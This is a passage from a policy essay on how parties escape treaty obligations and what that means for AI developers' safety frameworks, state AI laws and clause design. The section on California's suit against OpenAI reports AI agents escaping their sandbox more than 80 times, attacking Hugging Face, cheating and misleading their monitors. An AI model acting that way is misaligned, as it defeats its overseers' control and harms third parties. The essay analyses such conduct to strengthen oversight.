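The Ottawa convention's drafters foresaw that a state at war would want to use mines again. If a member is fighting an armed conflict when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict is over. The five states therefore had a reason to leave early, since the convention would have bound any of them that waited for an attack until the war ended.

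Ukraine had already missed that chance. In July 2025, it told the United Nations in a one-sentence notice that it was suspending the Ottawa Convention under the law of treaties from 17 July. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), the Ukrainian law behind the notice relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025) reports that the ministry had argued in June that Russia's mass use of mines gave the aggressor an advantage, and that such circumstances "could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined.

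The argument has some force, because when Ukraine signed in 1999, few people expected Russia to invade it on this scale. But Russia was already outside the convention, so Ukraine knew from the start that the convention would bind only Ukraine in a war between them. The drafters also foresaw war in general, since they wrote a rule for it. Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) goes further, arguing that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict at all.

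Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at Geneva, is less certain. In *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2026), he stresses that Article 62 excludes changes the parties actually foresaw, not every change they could have foreseen, and that what they foresaw must be proved. He thinks Ukraine might be able to argue that it consented on the assumption that it would not face a mine-laying enemy. But he notes that no international tribunal has accepted a plea of fundamental change since the Vienna Convention came into force, and that the mine ban applies in all circumstances.

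Other legal routes were also unavailable. Ukraine could not claim breach, because Russia had never joined the convention, or impossibility, because it was still physically able to comply. Kolb argues that even if the power to withdraw includes a lesser power to suspend, a suspension would have to wait until the end of the war, just as a withdrawal would. Even a valid claim under Article 62 would have required Ukraine to consult the other members first.

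Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the Mine Ban Convention. In December 2025, at a meeting Ukraine did not attend, the members declared that the convention does not allow suspension. They consider Ukraine still bound, but they have no practical way to stop it from laying mines, and few governments want to punish a country for how it resists an invasion.

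A clause that bars withdrawal once a trigger fires binds the parties that stayed, but it gives parties that see the trigger coming a reason to leave first, as Anthropic did with its pause commitment. Such a clause works better if its notice period is longer than the warning that parties usually get. Russia's neighbours had warning from 2022, so a six-month notice period left them plenty of time to withdraw.

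### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

Canada signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and ratified it in 2002, committing to reduce its greenhouse gas emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. Successive governments did too little, and by 2011 Canada had no realistic way of meeting the target through cuts at home.

On 12 December 2011, the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. According to China Daily (2011), Canada had to notify the United Nations by the end of the year to avoid being legally bound to pay what Kent called penalties of about $14 billion. Withdrawal takes a year, so notice in December 2011 let Canada leave shortly before the target period closed at the end of 2012.

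Calling the $14 billion "penalties" was misleading, because Kyoto's enforcement system imposed no fines. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, and lost the right to sell emission credits. The figure is better understood as the government's estimate of what it would cost to comply by buying credits abroad. *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, referred readers to the economist Andrew Leach on what staying would involve.

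In the compliance model, C was high and R was low even before Canada withdrew. Canada had already said it would not accept a new target, so there might have been no later period in which to recover the shortfall. Withdrawing mainly let the government avoid an official finding that it had broken its commitment.

Kent blamed the previous Liberal government for signing without acting, and argued that Kyoto could not work because it did not limit the two largest emitters, China and the United States. Canada had known about both gaps when it ratified, since the protocol had never given China a target and the United States had rejected the agreement in 2001. *Hitting Bottom* (2011), an article in the Toronto Star, called Kent's reasons a "familiar chain of justifications". The lack of limits on other countries was a weak reason to leave nine years after ratifying, though it may have been a good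 reason not to join.

Canada's withdrawal had mostly diplomatic consequences. Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011) noted that no other country had formally renounced the protocol. Japan and Russia also refused new targets but stayed in, so they avoided further cuts with less embarrassment than Canada.

### North Korea's one-day notice

A non-nuclear member of the NPT promises not to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify this. The duty to accept inspections is partly conditional. Routine inspections cover sites that the country declares, but if the evidence is inconsistent, the agency can demand a special inspection elsewhere.

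This condition was met in North Korea in 1993, when the agency authorised its inspectors to look beyond the reactor and reprocessing plant that the government had opened to them. The inspection could have revealed how much plutonium the country had produced. North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, saying that a military exercise threatened it and that the inspectors lacked objectivity, according to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005). After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect.

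The dispute resumed in late 2002, when North Korea announced that it would restart its reactor and, on 27 December, ordered the inspectors out, as the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* recounts. The IAEA adopted a resolution against North Korea on 6 January 2003. Four days later, North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate" withdrawal from the treaty and said it was also free of the inspection agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 2003). It called the withdrawal self-defence against American hostility and said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons "at this stage".

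North Korea argued in 2003 that it owed only one more day of notice, because it had served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993 before suspending its withdrawal. If this were valid, any member could serve almost a full notice once, suspend it, and keep the right to leave on one day's notice indefinitely. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, which suggests that a state wanting to leave later should give a new, full notice. North Korea could reply that it had only announced a "moratorium" and had never revoked its notice. Its 1993 reasons were also ten years old, while the treaty requires a departing state to identify the events that justify its exit.

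Nobody ruled on North Korea's status under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On the ordinary reading, its withdrawal took effect on 10 April 2003, but China and Russia blocked American-led efforts to agree on a Security Council statement, and the Acronym Institute described continuing confusion about the country's status. The Council imposed sanctions after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, more than three years too late for the treaty's notice period to serve its purpose.

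Even if North Korea left the treaty lawfully, it was still responsible for earlier breaches of its inspection duties. But once the inspectors had gone, outsiders had much less chance of establishing what those breaches were. A developer would create the same difficulty if it ended an outside evaluator's access just as the evaluator became suspicious.

### The United States and missile defence

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side wanted to know that its own missiles would get through, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. The United States gave up little under the treaty while it had no defence worth building. By 2001, President George W. Bush wanted to develop defences that the treaty prohibited.

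On 13 December 2001, Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Kellerhals quotes his conclusion that the treaty hindered the government's ability to develop ways of protecting Americans. In its formal notes, which the Arms Control Association reproduces in *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States invoked the supreme interests clause but named no Russian violation. It referred to states and other groups seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles, and said that some had recently shown a willingness to use such weapons against the United States.

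The September 11 attacks gave this explanation its urgency, but Bush had called for replacing the treaty in May, four months earlier. The attackers also used hijacked aircraft, which a missile defence would not have stopped. The spread of missile technology was a more serious reason, and the negotiators of 1972 had not faced it in the same form. Because the clause let Washington judge for itself, Washington never had to show which reason had been decisive.

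In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the U.S. decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty a mistake. He accepted that the treaty allowed withdrawal and said the decision did not threaten Russia's security, because Russian missiles could penetrate any defence.

In April 2000, Russia's parliament approved START II, an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. The ratification law listed an American exit from the ABM Treaty as a ground for Russia to withdraw from START II (Russian Life, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it. Russia lost little by following through, since START II had never come into force and would have required it to scrap its most valuable missiles.

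### Fired conditions and rising costs

| Case | What changed | Fired condition or rising cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Five states leaving the Ottawa convention | War with Russia seemed more likely | Rising cost, because the ban applied in peace and war alike |
| Ukraine | It was at war, which blocked its withdrawal | Fired condition |
| Canada | A fixed deadline approached | Rising cost |
| North Korea | Inspectors demanded access to undeclared sites | Fired condition |
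| United States | It wanted defences that the treaty banned | Rising cost |

The parties that faced only a growing burden withdrew with proper notice and little legal dispute. Ukraine and North Korea tried to escape their obligations after a condition had been met, and both needed strained legal arguments to do so. Ukraine was resisting an invasion and North Korea was hiding a weapons programme, but both had fewer lawful choices because they had waited.

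These cases are famous, so they can't show how often states behave this way. They do suggest that counting fired triggers would miss many important departures by states, as it would for AI developers.

### Argentina's growth bonds

Argentina stayed in its agreement, and the dispute was only over whether its economy had grown fast enough to require payment.

After defaulting on its debts, Argentina offered creditors new securities in 2005 and 2010, some of which would pay extra if its gross domestic product (GDP) did well. *Perhaps cry for me Argentina's bond appeal dismissed* (A&O Shearman, 2024) describes the extra payments as a sweetener for investors optimistic about the recovery. The trigger compared both the level of GDP and its growth with a "base case" written into the securities (Fountain Court Chambers, *Commercial Court decides EUR 1.33 billion Argentina sovereign debt claim*, 2023).

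The base case used 1993 prices. Real GDP values each year's output at the prices of a fixed base year, which statisticians update periodically because old prices distort the picture of a changing economy. In March 2014, Argentina moved its base year to 2004 and stopped publishing GDP in 1993 prices, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Commercial Court rules in favour of holders of GDP-linked securities*. Argentina said that growth in 2013 was too low on the new figures to require a payment, and it paid nothing for that year.

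The securities contained a clause for adjusting the base case if the base year changed. Argentina read it as requiring a single adjustment, while the investors argued that it required a new one every year, using the ratio between that year's GDP in new prices and its GDP in 1993 prices.

An invented example shows why this mattered so much. Suppose the base case requires growth of 3.2 percent, the old method gives actual growth of 5 percent, and the new method gives 3 percent. With a single adjustment, the required rate stays at 3.2 percent, so growth of 3 percent falls just short. With annual adjustment, the ratio of new to old GDP changes by 1.03/1.05, and the required rate becomes

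1.032 × (1.03/1.05) − 1 ≈ 1.2%.

Growth of 3 percent easily exceeds this. The annual method gives the same answer as comparing 5 percent with 3.2 percent in the old prices, so it preserves the bargain the investors accepted.

In *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023), the High Court in London ruled for the investors after a four-week trial. It ordered Argentina to pay about €1.33 billion, plus interest from December 2014 (Brick Court Chambers, *Judgment against the Republic of Argentina for EUR 1.330 billion*, 2023). The Court of Appeal dismissed Argentina's appeal in *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024). Argentina had argued that its reading of the clause was correct or, failing that, that the court should correct a drafting mistake.

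Argentina had legitimate reasons to improve its statistics, which the International Monetary Fund had formally censured in 2013, so changing the base year was not in itself a trick. But the government both owed the money and produced the figures, and it adopted the interpretation that saved it more than a billion euros. This is reinterpretation in the sense used for AI frameworks, except that the investors had a precise clause, a large financial stake and an independent court. They still waited more than eight years for a first judgment.

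AI developers change their measurements much more often than countries change a base year, because tests soon become too easy for new models. Without a rule for converting an old threshold to a new test's scale, even a good-faith improvement in measurement can change a developer's obligation.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The other participants were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in resolution 2231, which also included a way to restore the sanctions.

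Under paragraph 11, a participant could notify the Council that another had committed "significant non-performance". Within 30 days, the Council's president had to call a vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, as UN News (2025) explains. If the Council did not adopt it, the old sanctions returned automatically. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls this a reverse veto, because any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

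Britain, France and Germany sent such a notice on 28 August 2025. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three governments said Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said it had made reasonable proposals of its own.

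On 19 September the resolution to continue relief received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions, the United Nations reported. It needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for more time. Western governments hold that six earlier resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

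Sanctions on Iran returned because the 2015 resolution restored them by default if governments failed to agree on further relief. Had it required a vote to restore them, the nine governments that opposed further relief would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The default worked the other way in the European Union, where finance ministers had been able to spare France and Germany simply by failing to agree on the next step.

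Iran, Russia and China rejected the whole process. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, called the return of sanctions "unfair, unjust and illegal" (Rudaw, 2025). Iran argued that the United States had wrecked the deal by leaving it in 2018, that the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits, and that its nuclear expansion was a permitted response. Russia and China agreed that the three European states were themselves in breach and had not completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes. All three countries maintained that the remaining UN restrictions ended on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to expire.

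Their best legal argument resembles one from the Danube case, in which the Court held that Hungary's own earlier wrongdoing had weakened its right to terminate. But paragraph 11 required only a notice from a participant, not a finding that the participant had kept its own commitments. Participant status mattered in 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to treat it as a participant. Britain, France and Germany had never left, and in 2025 the Council held the vote that paragraph 11 required.

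The European states therefore had the stronger case on the text, though no court has settled the matter. A Western representative told the Council on 26 September that all United Nations members were obliged to comply fully with the restored sanctions. But each government has to enforce them itself, and two of the Council's five permanent members deny that they exist. Iran also moved to suspend a recent inspection agreement with the IAEA, so the return of sanctions made its nuclear programme harder to monitor.

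## Laws and clauses meant to bind a party after the trigger fires

Three American states have passed laws that require large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and the European Union imposes similar duties. How far these laws bind a developer once a trigger fires depends on whether the developer can still reinterpret, amend or abandon its framework.

### Three state laws

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

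SB 53 requires a developer to "comply with" its framework, which makes an open breach illegal. But the law sets no thresholds of its own and doesn't require anyone to promise a pause, so a developer that writes "we may consider a delay" will comply whether it delays or not.

Developers can change their own rules almost freely. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval or have to give advance notice. It could apparently change a rule, release a model under the new rule the next day and explain the change a month later. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the statute does not define "material modification", which leaves developers some room to decide that a change needs no explanation.

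Reinterpreting a framework is riskier than it was under purely voluntary policies. California's attorney general can ask a court to decide what a framework meant. California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith, and protects safety staff who report violations. In the compliance model, these provisions raise R, the loss from reneging, and d, the chance that outsiders discover a dishonest reading. However, a court would probably rule long after the release, and a vague framework makes almost any reading easier to defend.

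R rises only slightly, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and only the attorney general can seek it. Gallagher compares that penalty with Anthropic's revenue, which was then approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract or where federal law preempts it. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended preempting state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks.

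A watchdog accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote it, copying California's rules on compliance and amendment almost word for word. The New York version is slightly firmer in that developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and it lets a state office add reporting rules without a new statute. Before the act had bound anyone, the state cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

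Legislatures, like companies, can soften an obligation before it comes due. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law has no such requirement.

Illinois did adopt an audit requirement, which the governor signed into law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks. The auditor sees unredacted documents, cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and must describe any material deviation and the developer's reasons for it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

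These audits should catch many open breaches and some strained readings, but perhaps a year late. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor cannot fault an amendment that followed the rules. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee such auditors, and that Virginia is studying a similar scheme.

### The European code and the White House accord

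Signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign. Signatories use the code to show that they comply with the Act. A company that leaves the code must show another adequate way of meeting the same duties, so it gains little by withdrawing. If it breaches those duties, the European Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million.

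OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company meets the code, still leaves much room for reinterpretation. OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. If it has reasonable grounds to think the judgement no longer holds, it reassesses the model. But OpenAI sets the acceptable level of risk itself, and it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Commission could dispute that decision, but it would have to show that OpenAI's judgement was wrong given all the evidence.

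The White House accord has less legal force. Leading AI companies signed these voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. A company that abandons a voluntary commitment breaks no law, though it may not want to anger a government that buys its products and could regulate it.

### One document for the law and another for everything else

A developer can also limit its legal duties by choosing which document counts as its framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. In May 2026, OpenAI named its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53 and also kept its Preparedness Framework.

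OpenAI's two documents define the highest level of hacking ability in nearly the same words but impose different duties when a model reaches it. Under the voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of the model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal document contains no explicit duty to halt, but it commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. When OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, its clearest duty to stop was therefore in the voluntary document. Because the legal document refers to the voluntary one for some governance details, a prosecutor might argue that parts of both are binding, but that case would be harder to win.

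Gallagher makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, whose compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find Anthropic compliant, because the framework is so easy to follow. Gallagher concludes that audits will not solve the problem until someone other than the companies sets minimum standards.

This criticism is fair, but a single document would not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment. SB 53 would have let the company amend its RSP as long as it published its reasons within 30 days, and it published them with the new version. Keeping the documents separate matters more when a developer breaks a promise it has not removed.

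OpenAI explains that its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond current law, while its legal framework addresses specific regulatory duties. The voluntary framework uses its own definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on legal computing thresholds. This distinction is reasonable and could apply to Anthropic too. Company lawyers would remove ambitious goals if missing them carried a fine. Anthropic might also have been slower to disclose the eleven-month gap in its classifiers if that had meant admitting it broke the law. But a company that cites its voluntary policy to reassure governments is asking them to rely on promises it has left out of the enforceable document.

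Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, has defended laws that leave the content to companies. As Gallagher summarises the argument, the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write technical standards, but points out that bodies other than companies could. In American accounting, a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments set the outcomes they want from AI regulation and license private bodies to compete at developing ways to achieve them. These bodies could update a threshold quickly without profiting from a model's release, but if developers can choose among them, the bodies may also compete by being lenient.

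### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit mainly accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and giving the public a false impression of how safely it worked. According to the complaint, which bases its count on what OpenAI told investigators, the company's agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests, and it had made only 27 of those escapes public. Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

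The suit alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta's claim that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive because it was developing models that cheated, misled their monitors and attacked third parties. This claim depends on whether what OpenAI told the public matched what it did, not on whether a capability threshold was crossed. The nuisance claim concerns danger to the public and does not require a promise.

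OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab had identified. It said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the deception claim succeeds, developers will face more legal risk for breaking a promise they still advertise. Amending the policy wouldn't undo what they had already told the public, but announcing a change would remain much safer than breaking the promise while still advertising it. The civil penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, and a court order to change would be harder to treat as a business expense than a fine.

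SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Under the statute, losing control of a model is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury.

OpenAI had also made security commitments to California in a binding agreement when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico, reports that the commitments included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. A claim under that agreement would test a broken commitment more directly, and a company normally cannot unilaterally change an agreement with a state official.

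### Letting an outside body decide whether the trigger fired

None of the state laws prevents a developer from weakening its rules shortly before a release. Drafters can add terms that make this harder, such as having an outside body decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The developer then could not settle the question by reinterpreting its own results, but it could still amend the threshold, leave the scheme or ignore the decision.

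Painter called in 2025 for much more peer review of how companies interpret their tests. The licensed bodies in Hadfield and Clark's proposal could go beyond review and decide the interpretation themselves. Nobody had that power in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed by default when it released the model.

Outside bodies sometimes give unwelcome answers. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold, and the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay its bondholders. But the bondholders waited more than eight years for that judgment, and once the European Commission had the decisive say, it recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal. An outside body therefore needs a deadline and some protection from those it judges.

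### Making amendments wait

A waiting period on amendments stops a developer from changing a commitment to escape it, provided the period is longer than the warning the developer gets before the trigger fires. The waiting period must also cover deletion, or the developer can withdraw the commitment instead. It doesn't stop the developer from reinterpreting the commitment or openly breaching it.

METR asked in 2023 for assurance that changes would not be rushed, and Gallagher lists as a gap in current law the lack of any barrier to weakening commitments. A 90-day wait would have stopped Anthropic from excluding sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before the standard applied. It would also have kept the AI R&D-4 threshold in force until late May 2026. It would not have preserved the pause commitment, because Anthropic dropped it when its leaders thought the relevant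 thresholds might be up to two years away. Russia's neighbours likewise had far more warning than the six months' notice that the landmine convention required for withdrawal.

It may work better to hold each model to the text in force when its training began. The wait should cover only changes that weaken the rules, because a developer should be free to tighten them at once. Somebody must then decide which changes weaken the rules, and this can be difficult when a revision weakens some and tightens others, as version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP did.

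### Safeguards that apply unless someone votes to lift them

UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025 because keeping them suspended required a vote that failed. An AI clause could work the same way, with a restriction that stays in force until a panel votes to lift it. A developer could not escape the restriction by disputing the evidence, because inconclusive evidence would leave it in place.

AI developers have used a version of this default without the vote. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. This is the best evidence from AI that a default can work. OpenAI says in its legal framework that it has also treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, but it does not promise to do so in future.

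A default binds a developer only if the body that can lift it is willing to leave it in place. Congress overrode Medicare's automatic cuts every year from 2003 to 2015, so the developer's own board should not hold the vote. A high voting threshold carries a different risk, because if four of five panel members must agree, two can block a justified release indefinitely. The default also does not stop a developer from openly breaching the obligation, and a developer that can amend the clause can remove the vote.

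### Building safeguards before they are needed

Early preparation makes every route to reneging less tempting, though it rules none of them out. In the earlier model, a party with C = 40, R = 10 and V = 5 reneges because R + V is 15, which is less than C. If it has already spent 30 of the 40 on safeguards, complying costs another 10, which is less than 15, so it complies.

This also changes who signs. A sceptic who puts the chance of the trigger firing at 2 percent could sign the original promise expecting to give up almost nothing, but now has to spend 30 for certain in return for a benefit of 1. A drafter can reduce this problem by requiring the work only when tests show a model is approaching the threshold.

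Painter describes safety frameworks as roadmaps of the protections a company will need by the time each capability arrives. Someone at a startup told Painter that advanced security might require its whole team of 30 to stop research and work only on security. Painter therefore wants security experts to make such protection easier to adopt.

Anthropic and OpenAI had extensive safeguards against misuse ready when they released the models that needed them. But a company cannot prepare a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, and this is partly why Anthropic abandoned its higher safety levels.

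### Posting money in advance

A developer could deposit money with a trustee and agree to forfeit the money if it releases a model in breach. A large enough deposit deters open breach. For the party with C = 40, R = 10 and V = 5, a deposit of 25 is enough when everyone can see the breach. If the party can instead misread its own tests and outsiders would notice only half the time, the deposit has to be 60. A deposit deters amendment and withdrawal only if the developer cannot change the terms or recover the money while an obligation is pending.

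O'Keefe and colleagues' Windfall Clause is a related proposal for AI, since firms would sign a binding financial pledge long before it came due. But a firm would hand over no money until the profits arrived, so nobody would hold collateral if it refused to pay.

The savings accounts in the Philippines are the closest experimental evidence. The accounts increased saving on average, but most clients chose the smallest penalty, and most defaulted. A developer should therefore not choose the size of its own deposit. If the deposit earns a normal return, a large company that intends to comply gives up little by posting it, but a startup may need the money to operate.

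### Obligations that rise in steps

Most frameworks already divide obligations into steps. Painter describes a series of escalating red lines, SB 53 mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds", and OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for most risks. Each step requires less at once, which reduces the incentive to breach openly, and lets outsiders see early how the developer behaves. In theory, however, splitting up a burden helps mainly when rivals take matching steps.

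A company that commits to safeguards in steps can still drop the later ones. Anthropic put most of its ASL-3 protections in place, then removed the higher levels from its policy before reaching them. Commitments made in steps therefore need a limit on amendments. Medicare's postponed cuts suggest that they also need a rule against letting overdue safeguards pile up.

### A weak clause redrafted

Here is an invented clause of a familiar kind:

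> If we determine that a model gives novices significant help with biological weapons, we will apply appropriate safeguards and may delay its release. We may update this policy as our understanding improves.

The developer decides whether the trigger has fired, which safeguards are appropriate and whether to keep the clause. A redraft that uses all six devices might have these terms:

1. An evaluator that the developer neither chooses nor pays directly tests every new model. The trigger fires if novices using the model complete at least half of a listed set of laboratory tasks, and the evaluator decides who counts as a novice.
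2. If novices complete 30 percent, the developer must finish its safeguards and have outsiders try to break them before it trains a more capable model.
3. If the trigger fires, or the evaluator cannot rule this out within 60 days, the developer may not release the model until four members of a five-member independent panel vote to allow it.
4. Any change that weakens these terms, including their deletion, takes effect after 12 months and never applies to a model already in training.
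5. The developer deposits $2 billion with a trustee and forfeits it by releasing a model in breach. It can recover the money only once no model remains under these terms.

Suppose, as in the example at the start, that novices using a new model complete 60 percent of the tasks.

| Route | Under the weak clause | Under the redraft | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | The developer excludes anyone who took a biology course and reports 45 percent | The evaluator's decision stands | Hiding a model, or making it underperform in tests |
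| Goalpost-moving | It defines "significant help" as 75 percent | The new mark never applies to this model | Raising the mark early, for models not yet in training |
| Withdrawal | It deletes the clause | The clause still covers this model, and the trustee keeps the deposit | Leaving more than a year before training a dangerous model |
| Open breach | It releases the model without adequate safeguards | It loses $2 billion | Releasing anyway, if waiting would cost more |

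The result in the last row depends heavily on competition. If withholding the model would cost the developer $1.5 billion, the deposit is large enough to deter a release. If a rival's launch raises that cost to $3 billion, the developer gains $1 billion by breaking its promise, before counting the damage to its reputation. Only a court or regulator with the power to stop the release could then enforce the clause.

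The redraft also has no escape clause for a developer that believes stopping would increase the danger. Such a clause could require the same admissions as METR's, and Painter suggests that the developer might also demonstrate the dangerous capability directly to the government. If the developer also had to forfeit part of the deposit, using the clause would cost it money.

Few developers would accept these terms voluntarily, so signing them would be much better evidence of sincerity than signing the weak clause. But developers that refused would remain free to race, so a legislature would probably have to impose the terms to bind the whole industry.

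### When the rule itself is wrong

A clause that is harder to escape does more harm if its test is bad. Painter describes research tasks that METR designed to take experts eight hours. AI models already did about as well on them as people did in their first two hours, and Painter expected models to master tasks of that length soon. Future triggers might have to rely on something else, such as incident reports. A clause permanently tied to the original tasks could eventually flag every model, including harmless ones.

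Williams and Freund also think frameworks must keep changing as capabilities and risks grow, and they warn the industry against settling too early on one approach. Anthropic came to see detailed safeguards for distant capabilities as "overly rigid".

Even a good test can cause many mistaken halts if dangerous models are rare. Suppose five models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of them but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones, so about 70 percent of the halts will be mistakes. The rule is still worth having if a correct halt prevents more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. That seems likely for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but much less certain for a vaguer risk such as manipulation.

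The 12-month wait is the most dangerous part of the redraft in this respect, because it could keep a useless test in force for a year, and longer for models already in training. A sixth term could let the independent panel correct a test immediately if it finds the test measures the wrong thing. The developer could propose a correction but not vote on it, and neither the expense of complying nor a rival's progress would be enough to justify one. This would let technical standards change quickly, as Ball argues they need to, without giving the final decision to the company that wants to release the model.

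The panel could still be slow or simply mistaken, and Anthropic's difficulty in finding suitable reviewers suggests that it would be hard to staff.
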